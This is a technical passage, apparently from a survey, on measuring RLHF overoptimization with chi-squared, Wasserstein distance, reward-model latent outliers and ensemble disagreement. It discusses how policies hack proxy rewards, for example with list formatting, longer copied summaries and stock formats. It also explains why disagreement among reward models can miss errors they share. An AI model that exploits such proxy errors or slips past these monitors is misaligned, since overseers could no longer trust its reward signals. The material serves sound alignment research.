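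Alignment papers also use f-divergences to compare distributions other than the policy and its base. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) builds RL objectives from KL, chi-squared, total variation and other divergences between responses with above-average and below-average rewards. A large value means that the two groups are well separated. It does not measure how far the policy has moved from its base, so it cannot be the horizontal axis of an overoptimization plot.

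### Estimating chi-squared from samples

A developer can estimate chi-squared from the same sampled responses as KL by averaging their probability ratios instead of the logs and subtracting 1. But a few responses can determine almost the whole estimate. If 999 of 1,000 sampled responses became twice as likely and one became 100,000 times as likely, the estimate would be about 101, compared with 1 without that response.

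| Estimate | With the rare response | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 4.62 | 0.69 |
| Chi-squared | 101 | 1 |

Another sample of the same size could easily contain no such response, or two of them. The chi-squared estimate would then be about 1 or about 200, respectively, while the KL estimate would barely change.

The same thing can happen without a single extreme outlier. Suppose the log ratios of the optimized policy's responses follow a normal distribution, as they do when tilting is applied to normally distributed scores. At a KL of 5 nats, chi-squared is about 22,000, and half of it comes from roughly one response in 1,300. A sample of 1,000 will often contain none of these, so the chi-squared estimate will usually be far too low and occasionally far too high. The KL estimate from the same sample has a standard error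 of only 0.1 nats.

Long responses make the problem worse because probability ratios multiply from token to token. If chi-squared is 0.05 at every token, regardless of the preceding tokens, then a 200-token response has a chi-squared of 1.05²⁰⁰ − 1, or about 17,000, and a KL of about 5 nats. At 400 tokens, KL doubles to about 10 nats, while chi-squared rises to about 300 million. Adding up the token-level values is correct only for KL; for chi-squared it would give 10 for the shorter response, which is more than a thousand times too small. Longer responses can therefore move a policy far along a chi-squared axis even if its behaviour at each token has not changed further.

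Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this instability in their own training. To estimate chi-squared between occupancy measures, they discarded the top and bottom 1% of values, and they capped the penalty on any one action. Without the cap, numerical errors stopped the training, but making it ten times larger or smaller had little effect. These measures are sensible for a penalty, but discarding the top 1% also removes the responses that chi-squared is meant to emphasize. In the sample of 1,000, this would cut the estimate from 101 to 1.

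For best-of-n with few ties, the formula requires no sampling, and the result is convenient to report as log(1 + χ²), which is in nats like KL. For trained policies, the most useful addition to KL is the distribution of the log ratios, for example the median, 99th percentile and maximum. These take no extra computation, since the log ratios are already needed for KL, and they show whether a few responses have moved much further than the rest. For a developer who wants a single number, a Rényi divergence of order 1.5 is a reasonable compromise because it gives large ratios more weight than KL does but is less sensitive to one outlier than chi-squared.

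Any report of a sampled chi-squared should include the sample size and the share of the estimate that comes from the largest ratio. In the sample of 1,000 that share is 98%, so the estimate is unreliable. Total variation is easier to estimate. Each response contributes between 0 and 1, so 1,000 responses are enough for a standard error below 0.02. But by n = 64 the values are too close to 1 to distinguish policies optimized to very different degrees, even with this precision.

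## Wasserstein and other distances that use similarity between responses

An f-divergence depends only on how much the probability of each response changed, not on what the responses mean. Suppose a model is describing a picture of a small cat, and its next word is "cat" with probability 0.90, "kitten" with probability 0.05 and "table" with probability 0.05. One optimized policy swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". The first still describes the picture correctly and the second usually doesn't, but every f-divergence gives the two policies the same value.

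Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a similar example to argue for the Wasserstein distance, which takes similarity into account. It treats probability as something to be moved from one response to another, at a cost that is low for similar responses and high for dissimilar ones. A transport plan lists how much probability moves between each pair of responses, and it must turn the base policy exactly into the optimized one. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest such plan:

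W = minimum over plans of the sum of [probability moved × cost of the move]

Suppose the distance between "cat" and "kitten" is 0.2, and the distance between "table" and either of them is 1. Each optimized policy requires moving 0.85 of the probability, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 for the first policy and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for the second.

| Measure | "Cat" to "kitten" | "Cat" to "table" |
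|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Chi-squared | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Total variation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Wasserstein | 0.17 | 0.85 |

If every move between different words cost 1, the Wasserstein distance would equal total variation.

A cost based on similarity would also give little weight to changes that affect neither reward. Such changes may inflate PPO's KL. In the earlier example with two answers, each in two equally good wordings, dropping one wording of each answer raised KL more than sixfold. If a move between answers has a cost of 1 and a move between wordings of the same answer has a cost of 0.05, the Wasserstein distance rises only from 0.25 to 0.2625.

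However, the Wasserstein distance can fall as optimization gets stronger. Suppose the proxy reward ranks "kitten" highest, then "table", then "cat". Best-of-n initially shifts probability from "cat" to both "table" and "kitten", and the distance reaches 0.31 at n = 17. As n increases further, "kitten" replaces "table". Because "kitten" is closer to "cat" than "table" is, the distance falls to 0.20 at n = 50. KL rises from 1.55 to 2.69 nats over the same range. A developer watching only the Wasserstein distance could wrongly conclude that the policy was returning to its starting point.

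### The limit on changes in reward

The Wasserstein distance is a natural unit for optimization if similar responses have similar rewards. The Lipschitz constant L of a reward is the largest difference in reward between any two responses, divided by the cost of moving between them. It gives the limit

change in average reward ≤ L × W

The bound holds because moving a portion of probability changes the average reward by at most L times the portion's size times the distance it moves. Under the optimal transport plan, the products of size and distance add up to W, so the average reward changes by at most L × W. If L is 2 in the example, the average reward can change by at most 0.34 under the policy that prefers "kitten" and by at most 1.7 under the one that prefers "table".

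The Wasserstein limit depends on how quickly reward changes between neighbouring responses, whereas the limits for KL, chi-squared and total variation depend on how rewards are distributed under the base policy. For any cost that behaves like an ordinary distance, some reward with constant L reaches the Wasserstein limit exactly, so a tighter limit would need more information about the reward. Robust optimization uses the same distance differently, optimizing for the worst case among all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data.

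The limit is of little use when the proxy has adversarial errors, meaning that a small edit to a response causes a large jump in its score. Suppose that adding a certain phrase moves a response a distance of 0.05 but raises its proxy reward by 5 points. L is then at least 100. A policy that adds the phrase to every response gains 5 points of proxy reward at a Wasserstein distance of only 0.05. If the base policy added the phrase once in a million responses, whatever else the response contained, the KL would be 13.8 nats, so KL would show this kind of exploitation clearly.

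A large proxy gain at a small distance could be a warning sign if the gold reward is known to be smooth. With a gold Lipschitz constant of 2, the gold reward in this example could rise by at most 0.1, so at least 4.9 of the proxy's 5-point gain must come from its errors. But gold reward often isn't smooth either, because a small edit, such as adding "not" to a sentence or changing one digit of a calculation, can make a correct answer wrong.

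### Computing the distance for a language model

Na and colleagues wanted to replace the KL penalty in RLHF, so they needed a distance that takes little enough compute to use at every training step. They compare the policies one token at a time. Given the prompt and the response so far, the current policy and the base policy each assign a probability to every possible next token. Na and colleagues measure the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions and add up the distances over the response.

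The cost of moving between two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens in the model's input. The embeddings come from the base policy and stay fixed, so the costs don't change as the policy trains.

Finding the cheapest plan exactly is a linear programming problem with one variable for every pair of tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 10 billion pairs. The researchers therefore use the Sinkhorn distance, an approximation that also rewards the plan for being spread out:

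Sinkhorn distance = minimum over plans of [total cost − entropy of the plan ÷ η]

Entropy is higher when the plan divides probability among more pairs, and the approximation approaches the Wasserstein distance as η grows. The main experiments use η = 100. The best plan now has a simple form, in which the probability moved from token i to token j is

uᵢ × exp(−η × cost) × vⱼ

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the factors u and v by repeatedly adjusting u so that the plan's rows add up to one policy's probabilities, then v so that the columns add up to the other's. The researchers ran up to 10 rounds for summarization and 50 for dialogue.

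They also shorten the calculation in two ways. For each token, they allow probability to move only to its 512 nearest neighbours. They then keep only the 128 most likely tokens under each policy, plus the token the policy produced, and combine the remaining probability into a single dummy token, leaving at most 258 tokens to compare at each position. Training took only 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty, although peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

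Using the distance as a penalty requires a value for each token that the policy produces. The Sinkhorn calculation provides one, called a dual variable, which indicates how quickly the distance would grow if the policy gave that token more probability. PPO then subtracts a multiple of the dual variable from the reward, just as it subtracts a multiple of the log probability ratio under a KL penalty.

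Some of these shortcuts work better in a training penalty than in a measure of how hard a policy has been optimized. The dual potentials are determined only up to an added constant, so their average over a response is not the distance. The entropy term also makes a policy's Sinkhorn distance from itself slightly negative instead of zero, but subtracting the average of the two policies' self-distances removes this offset. Ruling out moves between distant tokens may distort the large changes in meaning that the measure should capture. Someone measuring finished policies can avoid this by including every pair of tokens, which is easy because 258 tokens have only about 67,000 pairs.

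### Results with Wasserstein as a penalty

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Gemma-2B to summarize Reddit posts (TL;DR) and to hold helpful, harmless conversations (HH-RLHF). They used the same training settings for every penalty and chose each penalty's strength by searching over eight values. They then had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses to 50 randomly chosen prompts, and repeated this five times. The table gives the win rates against the base policy and against the policy trained with a KL penalty.

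| Penalty | TL;DR, against base | TL;DR, against KL | HH-RLHF, against base | HH-RLHF, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| Chi-squared | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
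| Wasserstein | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

Forward KL is KL with the roles of the two policies reversed, and the Jensen–Shannon and α-divergences are other f-divergences.

The Wasserstein penalty has the highest win rate in every column. With 250 comparisons, a win rate near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the advantage over KL is unlikely to be due to chance in the judging. The difference between Wasserstein and chi-squared on TL;DR, 0.608 against 0.540, is less certain. The standard error also excludes variation between training runs, which can be large, as one bad seed among Laidlaw and colleagues' KL policies showed. The advantage was smaller with other models, with win rates of 0.532 for Gemma-7B on TL;DR and 0.560 for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on HH-RLHF.

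The correlation between the two penalties during training on TL;DR is more relevant to the choice of axis. It was 0.917, which suggests that the two measures would usually rank the policies from such a run in a similar order. Replacing KL with the Wasserstein distance would then mostly change the spacing of points along the curve. The correlation is weak evidence about comparisons between methods, though, because any two measures that rise during training, such as training steps and KL, will be strongly correlated within a run.

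Na and colleagues also fitted a line to the two penalties and interpreted its slope of 0.579 as showing that the Wasserstein penalty is more lenient. But they had first multiplied each penalty by its strength, which was ten times as large for Wasserstein as for KL. Doubling the Wasserstein strength would double the slope for the same policies, so the slope isn't a conversion rate between the two distances.

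One test of whether the penalty reflects meaning compared it with BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts by matching their words' embeddings in context. The test measured the BERTScore between responses from the base and optimized policies, and correlated it with the negative of each penalty. A positive correlation means that a lower penalty goes with more similar responses.

| Penalty | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
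|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| Wasserstein | 0.216 | 0.175 |

Wasserstein does better on both datasets, but even a correlation of 0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in BERTScore. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise, since two responses sampled from the same policy can also differ a lot. Still, these correlations are weak evidence that the total over tokens measures how far the meaning of whole responses has moved.

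The paper doesn't plot gold reward against either distance or include best-of-n, so it doesn't show whether gold reward peaks at similar Wasserstein distances for different methods. Testing this would only require calculating the Wasserstein distance for each policy from an experiment like Gao and colleagues'.

### Choices that change the distance

KL has a single value for a given pair of policies, but the Wasserstein distance also depends on what the researcher compares, how they represent it and how they measure the distance between individual items.

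A token-level distance can be misleading because meaning depends on the whole response. A policy that only reorders its sentences can have a large token-level distance even though its responses mean the same thing. The distance can also be small when the meaning changes a lot, because words with opposite meanings, such as "increase" and "decrease", often appear in similar contexts and may have similar embeddings. The sum over tokens also tends to grow with the length of the response, as KL does.

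The alternative is to compare whole responses. A developer could draw 100 responses to each prompt from each policy, turn every response into a vector with a text-embedding model, and pair the responses across the two sets so that the total distance is as small as possible. The average distance within pairs estimates the Wasserstein distance. On average, this estimate is above zero even when the policies are identical, because two random samples rarely match exactly. For two equally likely answers a distance of 1 apart, this offset is about 0.056 with samples of 100. It will be much larger for long responses, which are nearly all different from one another. The developer should measure it by comparing two sets of responses from the base policy.

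The choice of embedding also matters. When Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B using distances from the larger Gemma-7B's embeddings, the win rate against KL was 0.556, compared with 0.608 using Gemma-2B's own embeddings. They suggest that a policy works best with the geometry of its own embeddings. That may be right for a penalty, although the difference is small for this number of comparisons. But comparing several models on one axis requires the same embedding for all of them. Distances from different embeddings also have no common unit. Dividing them by the average distance between two base-policy responses to the same prompt would make them more comparable.

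Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors, gave a win rate of 0.644. This isn't clearly better than the 0.608 for Euclidean distance, given the spread of 0.047 across the five evaluations. Stopping the Sinkhorn algorithm after 5 rounds instead of 10 lowered the win rate to 0.328, so a report of a Sinkhorn distance should state whether the calculation converged.

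Two extreme examples show how much the choice of cost can affect an overoptimization plot. If every pair of different responses costs 1, the distance is total variation. If the cost is the difference between the two responses' proxy rewards, the distance for best-of-n and exponential tilting is exactly the gain in average proxy reward, because both methods only move probability towards responses with higher proxy reward. In the earlier example with normal scores, the two methods' peaks nearly coincide when plotted against this gain, but not when plotted against total variation. Whether a Wasserstein distance makes the peaks coincide therefore depends on whether its cost captures the differences between responses that matter for reward.

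### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

A reward model is an obvious source for a distance between responses, because it has learned to represent them in a way that helps predict preferences. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2024) looks for signs of overoptimization in a reward model's latent space, the set of vectors the model computes just before producing a score. The reward model is trained with an information bottleneck. An encoder turns each response into a random vector, and a small network predicts the reward from that vector alone. Training encourages correct predictions of preferences and penalizes the amount of information the vector carries about the response. The model should therefore discard features that don't help predict preferences, such as length for its own sake.

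The researchers measured how far an optimized policy had moved in this space with what they call the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). They grouped the optimized policy's responses into clusters, multiplied the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest base-policy response by the number of responses in the cluster, and added up the results. If 90 responses form a cluster whose centre is 0.2 from the nearest base-policy response and 10 form another whose centre is 6 away, the CSI is 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 6 = 78. Because the CSI is a sum rather than an average, it is comparable only between samples of the same size.

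The CSI resembles a Wasserstein distance in which many responses can be matched to the same base response, so it doesn't reflect a loss of variety. A policy that always gave the same typical base response would have a CSI near zero but a substantial Wasserstein distance.

When a 7-billion-parameter chat model was optimized against a standard reward model, the CSI on one set of prompts jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high. It remained much lower when InfoRM was the proxy. The jumps coincided with outliers appearing in the latent space on all 16 datasets tested, but this is nearly true by definition, since the CSI measures outliers. GPT-4's labels provide more independent evidence. Most of the responses it labeled overcautious, off-topic or repetitive lay far from the base policy's.

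They also ran simulations with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. As KL increased, gold reward declined under a standard proxy but kept rising under InfoRM. The main experiments didn't plot gold reward against the CSI, so the CSI at which gold reward peaks is unknown.

The successor paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), replaces the CSI with the Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a response lies from the average base response, relative to how widely the base responses are spread in each direction. A shift of 0.5 counts as 5 in a direction where the base responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, but as 0.25 where the standard deviation is 2. Miao, Ding and colleagues tested the measure on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. The responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward had much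 larger distances than the optimized policy's other responses. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two groups.

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's responses that are so far from the base model's responses that fewer than 1% of base responses should be as distant, assuming the base vectors are normally distributed. Under standard reward models, the MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. It is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of how hard a policy has been optimized. It hardly changes before outliers appear, even as the policy changes, and it can't exceed 100%. The average Mahalanobis distance would probably be a better measure of optimization because it can also reflect smaller changes.

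Both measures require training an InfoRM model, because outliers in a standard reward model's latent space didn't reliably indicate exploitation. A developer can still optimize against a standard reward model and use InfoRM only for measurement, as in some of the experiments.

Latent distance comes closer than KL to distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones, since the latent space is meant to keep only what matters for preferences. It also fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that gold reward falls when a policy moves towards responses unlike the proxy's training data. But a response that is far better than anything the base policy produces could also be an outlier. The 2025 experiments also tracked GPT-4's preferences instead of a gold reward, and GPT-4 had labelled the exploitative responses too, so any errors in its judgement would affect both results.

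Miao and colleagues also used the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty. With InfoRM as the reward model for Llama2-7B, the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons against a policy trained with a KL penalty and lost 13% on helpfulness prompts, and won 30% and lost 24% on harmlessness prompts. They show that, if reward is a linear function of the latent vector and the preference data come from the base policy, optimizing with this penalty is equivalent to optimizing a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The estimate is lower for responses far from the base policy's because the preference data contain less information about them.

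## Using the reward model's uncertainty as the axis

A pessimistic estimate of the reward requires a measure of the reward's uncertainty, and that measure could itself serve as the axis. It would show how far the policy has moved into responses on which the proxy is unreliable, rather than how far it has moved overall. A policy that gained 2 nats of KL among responses the proxy scores badly could advance much further along this axis than one that gained 20 nats among responses the proxy scores accurately. If Gao and colleagues are right that gold reward falls mostly because the policy reaches responses unlike the proxy's training data, uncertainty is more closely related than KL to the cause of the fall.

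### Computing ensemble disagreement

The usual estimate comes from an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random seeds. Ensemble disagreement is the variance of their scores for one response, averaged over the policy's responses. The models should give similar scores where the training data are informative. Elsewhere their scores depend more on accidents of training and tend to spread out. Suppose four models score two responses to the same prompt:

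| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Response B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

Response B's scores differ from their mean by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the average of the squared differences is 1.25. B has the higher mean, but its score is much less certain.

To use disagreement as an axis, a developer would train four or five reward models and sample responses from the policy at each checkpoint, using the same held-out prompts each time. The developer would then compute the variance of the reward models' scores for each response, average it over the responses, and divide by the base policy's average. A value of 3 means the average variance is three times as high for the current policy's responses as for the base policy's. For best-of-n, the developer can compute the whole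 curve from one large set of responses per prompt, using the same subset weights as for proxy reward.

The models' scores first need a common zero, because training on comparisons determines only the differences between a model's scores. If both of Model 1's scores were 5 higher, A's variance would rise from 0.02 to 5.2, even though no model's ranking would change. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) prevent this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A developer with finished models can instead recentre each model's scores for each prompt, as with proxy reward.

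Rank correlation avoids the problem because it doesn't require reward models to share a zero or a unit. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. But as a policy's responses become more alike, small errors are enough to reorder them, so agreement can fall even if the errors haven't grown.

Training and running five full reward models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less because they share one network and differ only in their linear heads, the final layers that turn the network's features into a score. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared network, worked better against reward hacking than linear heads did. That makes sense, because linear heads can disagree only about how to weight the features. If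 the features omit something important, such as whether a quoted fact is true, every head misses it.

### How disagreement changed during training

Coste and colleagues' 2023 experiments remain the most direct record of disagreement among reward models during optimization. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, but with different initial weights in the scoring layer and a different order of examples. The researchers combined the scores in three ways. Mean optimization uses the average, worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. In the example, the mean favours B, while the lowest score favours A by 0.8 to 0. Uncertainty-weighted optimization also favours A, by 0.99 to 0.88, when the variance is multiplied by 0.5.

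With best-of-n and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three objectives improved final gold reward over a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gold reward never declined under the two conservative objectives, but it did under the mean with noisy labels. With PPO, the conservative objectives reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered its final gold reward. Ensembles of four or five members did noticeably better than ensembles of three.

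Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between members over the PPO runs:

| Labels | Optimizing the mean | Penalizing the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rose to almost 3 times its starting value | Rose by a relatively small amount |
| 25% wrong | Rose to about 2.5 times its starting value | Rose by about 20% |

The first column supports using uncertainty as the axis, since disagreement grew substantially as the policy exploited the ensemble. But the second column shows that once the objective penalizes disagreement, the policy can keep changing while disagreement hardly moves. Without a KL penalty, these runs still overoptimized somewhat. Disagreement is therefore a poor axis for methods that use it to restrain the policy.

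Dividing disagreement by its starting value also doesn't make different ensembles comparable. Disagreement began much higher with noisy labels, so it rose by a smaller factor than with clean labels, even though the proxies trained on noisy labels were worse. A threshold of 2.5 times the starting disagreement, learned from one ensemble, could be too early or too late a stopping point for another.

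Eisenstein and colleagues saw the same trend when they trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. The rank correlation between reward models fell during training, and fell further when the KL penalty was weak.

### Larger errors and lucky errors

Optimization can increase the proxy's error by selecting responses that the proxy happens to overrate, or by moving the policy to responses on which the proxy's errors are larger. Disagreement between reward models doesn't always reveal that overrated responses are being selected.

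Suppose that quality and the errors of four reward models are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Best-of-100 selection on the models' mean score raises that score by 2.80, of which 2.24 is real quality and 0.56 is error. Disagreement among the models stays at 0.75 because, under these assumptions, the differences between their scores are independent of the mean, so selecting for a high mean doesn't change them.

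So when disagreement nearly tripled in Coste and colleagues' runs, the policy had probably reached responses on which the models' errors were larger. Gao and colleagues associate this failure with β, the constant that governs the decline in gold reward. They associate α with the loss from selecting for ordinary noise, which could leave disagreement unchanged.

If the policy is optimized against just one of the four models, best-of-100 raises disagreement from 0.75 to about 1.26, because that model's score rises well above the others. Disagreement among four other models with independent errors would stay at 0.75. Anyone reporting disagreement should therefore state whether the ensemble includes the optimized proxy.

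A developer who optimizes a single proxy can also compare its score with the average score from the other reward models. The sign of the difference shows whether the proxy is overrating the policy's responses. Eisenstein and colleagues did this for best-of-n and found that the winning responses scored lower under other reward models than under the one that selected them. The difference was larger when the other models came from a separate pretraining run.

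### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error that they all make. To test how much the source of an ensemble's diversity matters, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

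The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with standard deviations of less than one percentage point. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time, on both the summarization and the dialogue task. Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed improved the policy more than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed. With the largest models, best-of-n summaries were better than the base policy's summaries 90.0% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model.

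Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% under the ensemble and three of its members, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them would have given little warning.

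Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from the data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Overoptimization can take a policy into that region. The same problem affected their evaluation, in which a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data.

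Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra. Write each model's score as quality plus an error common to all J models plus an error of its own. If the errors are independent of one another, then

error variance of the mean score = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(own)

The shared error appears only in the first formula. Here are two ensembles of four models whose individual errors have the same total variance:

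| | Separate errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error | 0 | 0.75 |
| Variance of each model's own error | 1 | 0.25 |
| Disagreement | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Error variance of the mean score | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Limit on overstatement at best-of-100 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The ensemble with a quarter of the disagreement has more than three times the error variance. The last row uses their upper bound on how much the mean score overstates the winner's quality on average. For normal errors, this bound is √(2v log n), where v is the error variance of the mean.

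They also prove that no statistic computed from the scores alone can recover the error the models share. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if the models were accurate and lists really were one point better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or checkable answers, or further assumptions about the errors.

In one test by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That figure may be too low, because they measured the reward models' errors against another learned judge, and by their own algebra any noise in that judge looks like an error the models share. Using two independent judges would remove this distortion. But on open-ended prompts, the scores of two held-out judges had a rank correlation of −0.21, so at least one of them measured quality poorly.

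### Uncertainty in the objective

Most recent work uses uncertainty to change what the policy optimizes rather than to measure how hard it has been optimized. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) incorporates uncertainty estimates from ensembles or prompted language models into policy optimization. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts rewards according to uncertainty in both the reward model and people's preferences. Distinguishing these two kinds of uncertainty also matters when using uncertainty as an axis, because the models in an ensemble can give a response similar scores even when people are evenly split on it.

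Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste and colleagues' three objectives are limits or approximations of one formula:

effective reward = −λ × log [average over the models of exp(−reward/λ)]

Here λ is the weight of the KL penalty. As λ grows, the effective reward approaches the mean, and as λ shrinks, it approaches the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the mean minus variance/(2λ), so the same disagreement lowers the effective reward more when the KL penalty is weaker. With λ = 1, response A gets 0.99 and response B gets 0.95.

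Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) represent reward uncertainty without an ensemble in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward. Unlike a Wasserstein penalty on the policy, it doesn't limit how far the policy can move. In the version they use for training, the set contains every list of possible true average rewards whose absolute differences from the proxy's scores add up to at most a budget δ for each prompt.

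Standard robust optimization chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward within this set. Wang and colleagues consider this too cautious and minimize worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy for the true reward.

Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. The worst case for reward takes 2 points from the likeliest response, so the standard method splits the probability evenly between the top two. The worst case for regret adds 2 points to a response that the policy produces too rarely. An even split could then lose 1.5 points, and always choosing the top response could lose 1. Giving the top response 75% and the second 25% is the best hedge against errors that still uses the proxy's ranking, and it limits the loss to 0.75.

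They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with nine methods, averaged most results over five seeds, and scored the policies with a separate, larger "gold" reward model. The table shows each method at its highest gold reward.

| Method | Gold gain | Proxy gain | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
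| Behaviour-supported regularization | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The full regret method had the highest gold reward, but the simpler version did no better than PPO. The experiments also used gold scores to set the initial budget and tune other settings, which may account for part of the gain. Both ensemble methods peaked below plain PPO, contrary to Coste and colleagues' results.

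The table also offers a rare comparison of where different methods peak. Across methods, KL at the peak varies by a factor of 1.64 and its square root by 1.28, while proxy gain varies by 1.23. Proxy gain is therefore only slightly more consistent than the square root of KL, and several of the methods optimized an altered reward instead of the plain proxy.

Wang and colleagues argue that a KL limit keeps the policy close to the base policy but doesn't fix the proxy, so training still maximizes a flawed reward. The limit reduces the possible damage, but it also rules out good policies that are further away. The argument is sound, but a developer who can't fix the proxy still needs to know when to stop optimizing.

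Their own method also relies on KL. The full version increases δ in proportion to the policy's KL. They justify this with an inequality in which the proxy's average error is at most a multiple of KL plus a constant that depends on the proxy's errors under the base policy. That constant can be infinite if the errors are heavy-tailed, and the inequality gives only an upper bound on the error. In effect, they use KL as a stand-in for the uncertainty that an ensemble is meant to measure directly.

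### Does disagreement work as an axis?

Measuring ensemble disagreement requires no gold labels, but disagreement can fall as optimization continues. Suppose that 89% of the base policy's responses are ordinary, 10% are unusual and 1% follow a stock format, with disagreement of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.2 respectively. Suppose also that the ensemble's mean score ranks the stock format highest and ordinary responses lowest. At n = 20, best-of-n mostly selects unusual responses, and average disagreement has risen from 0.37 to 0.79. By n = 500, nearly every selected response follows the stock format, and disagreement has fallen to 0.21, below its starting value. If the ensemble members are all wrong to favour the stock format, the policy would appear safest on this axis when it is exploiting the proxy most.

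Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, come closest to testing disagreement against true performance. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, each with a different penalty for moving away from the base model. They then optimized each version against the mean of three reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers.

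| DPO penalty | Average disagreement | Cumulative gap between proxy and true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Middle | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| High | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Disagreement and the gap rank the three runs in the same order, but from the middle to the high penalty, disagreement rose by only 3% while the gap more than tripled. The gap is hard to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues divide each reward by its starting value, and in one run the gap reached about −3 million, probably because a starting value was close to zero. They give no numbers for the correlation between disagreement and the gap within each run, only descriptions from "moderate" to "highest". With three runs, this is very weak evidence.

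None of these papers plots gold reward against disagreement. Coste and colleagues and Wang and colleagues plot it against KL, and Eisenstein and colleagues plot it against KL and n. It is therefore an open question whether gold reward peaks at similar levels of disagreement for different methods. Coste and colleagues recorded both quantities for PPO, so they could replot those runs without any new training. To compare them with best-of-n, they would only need the individual reward models' scores for responses they have already sampled.

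## What a single number hides about the direction of movement

Each of these axes reduces a policy's movement to one number. Two policies can have the same number even though one moved towards better responses and the other towards the proxy's errors. A small example that can be solved exactly shows when this happens.

### Three methods with the same proxy

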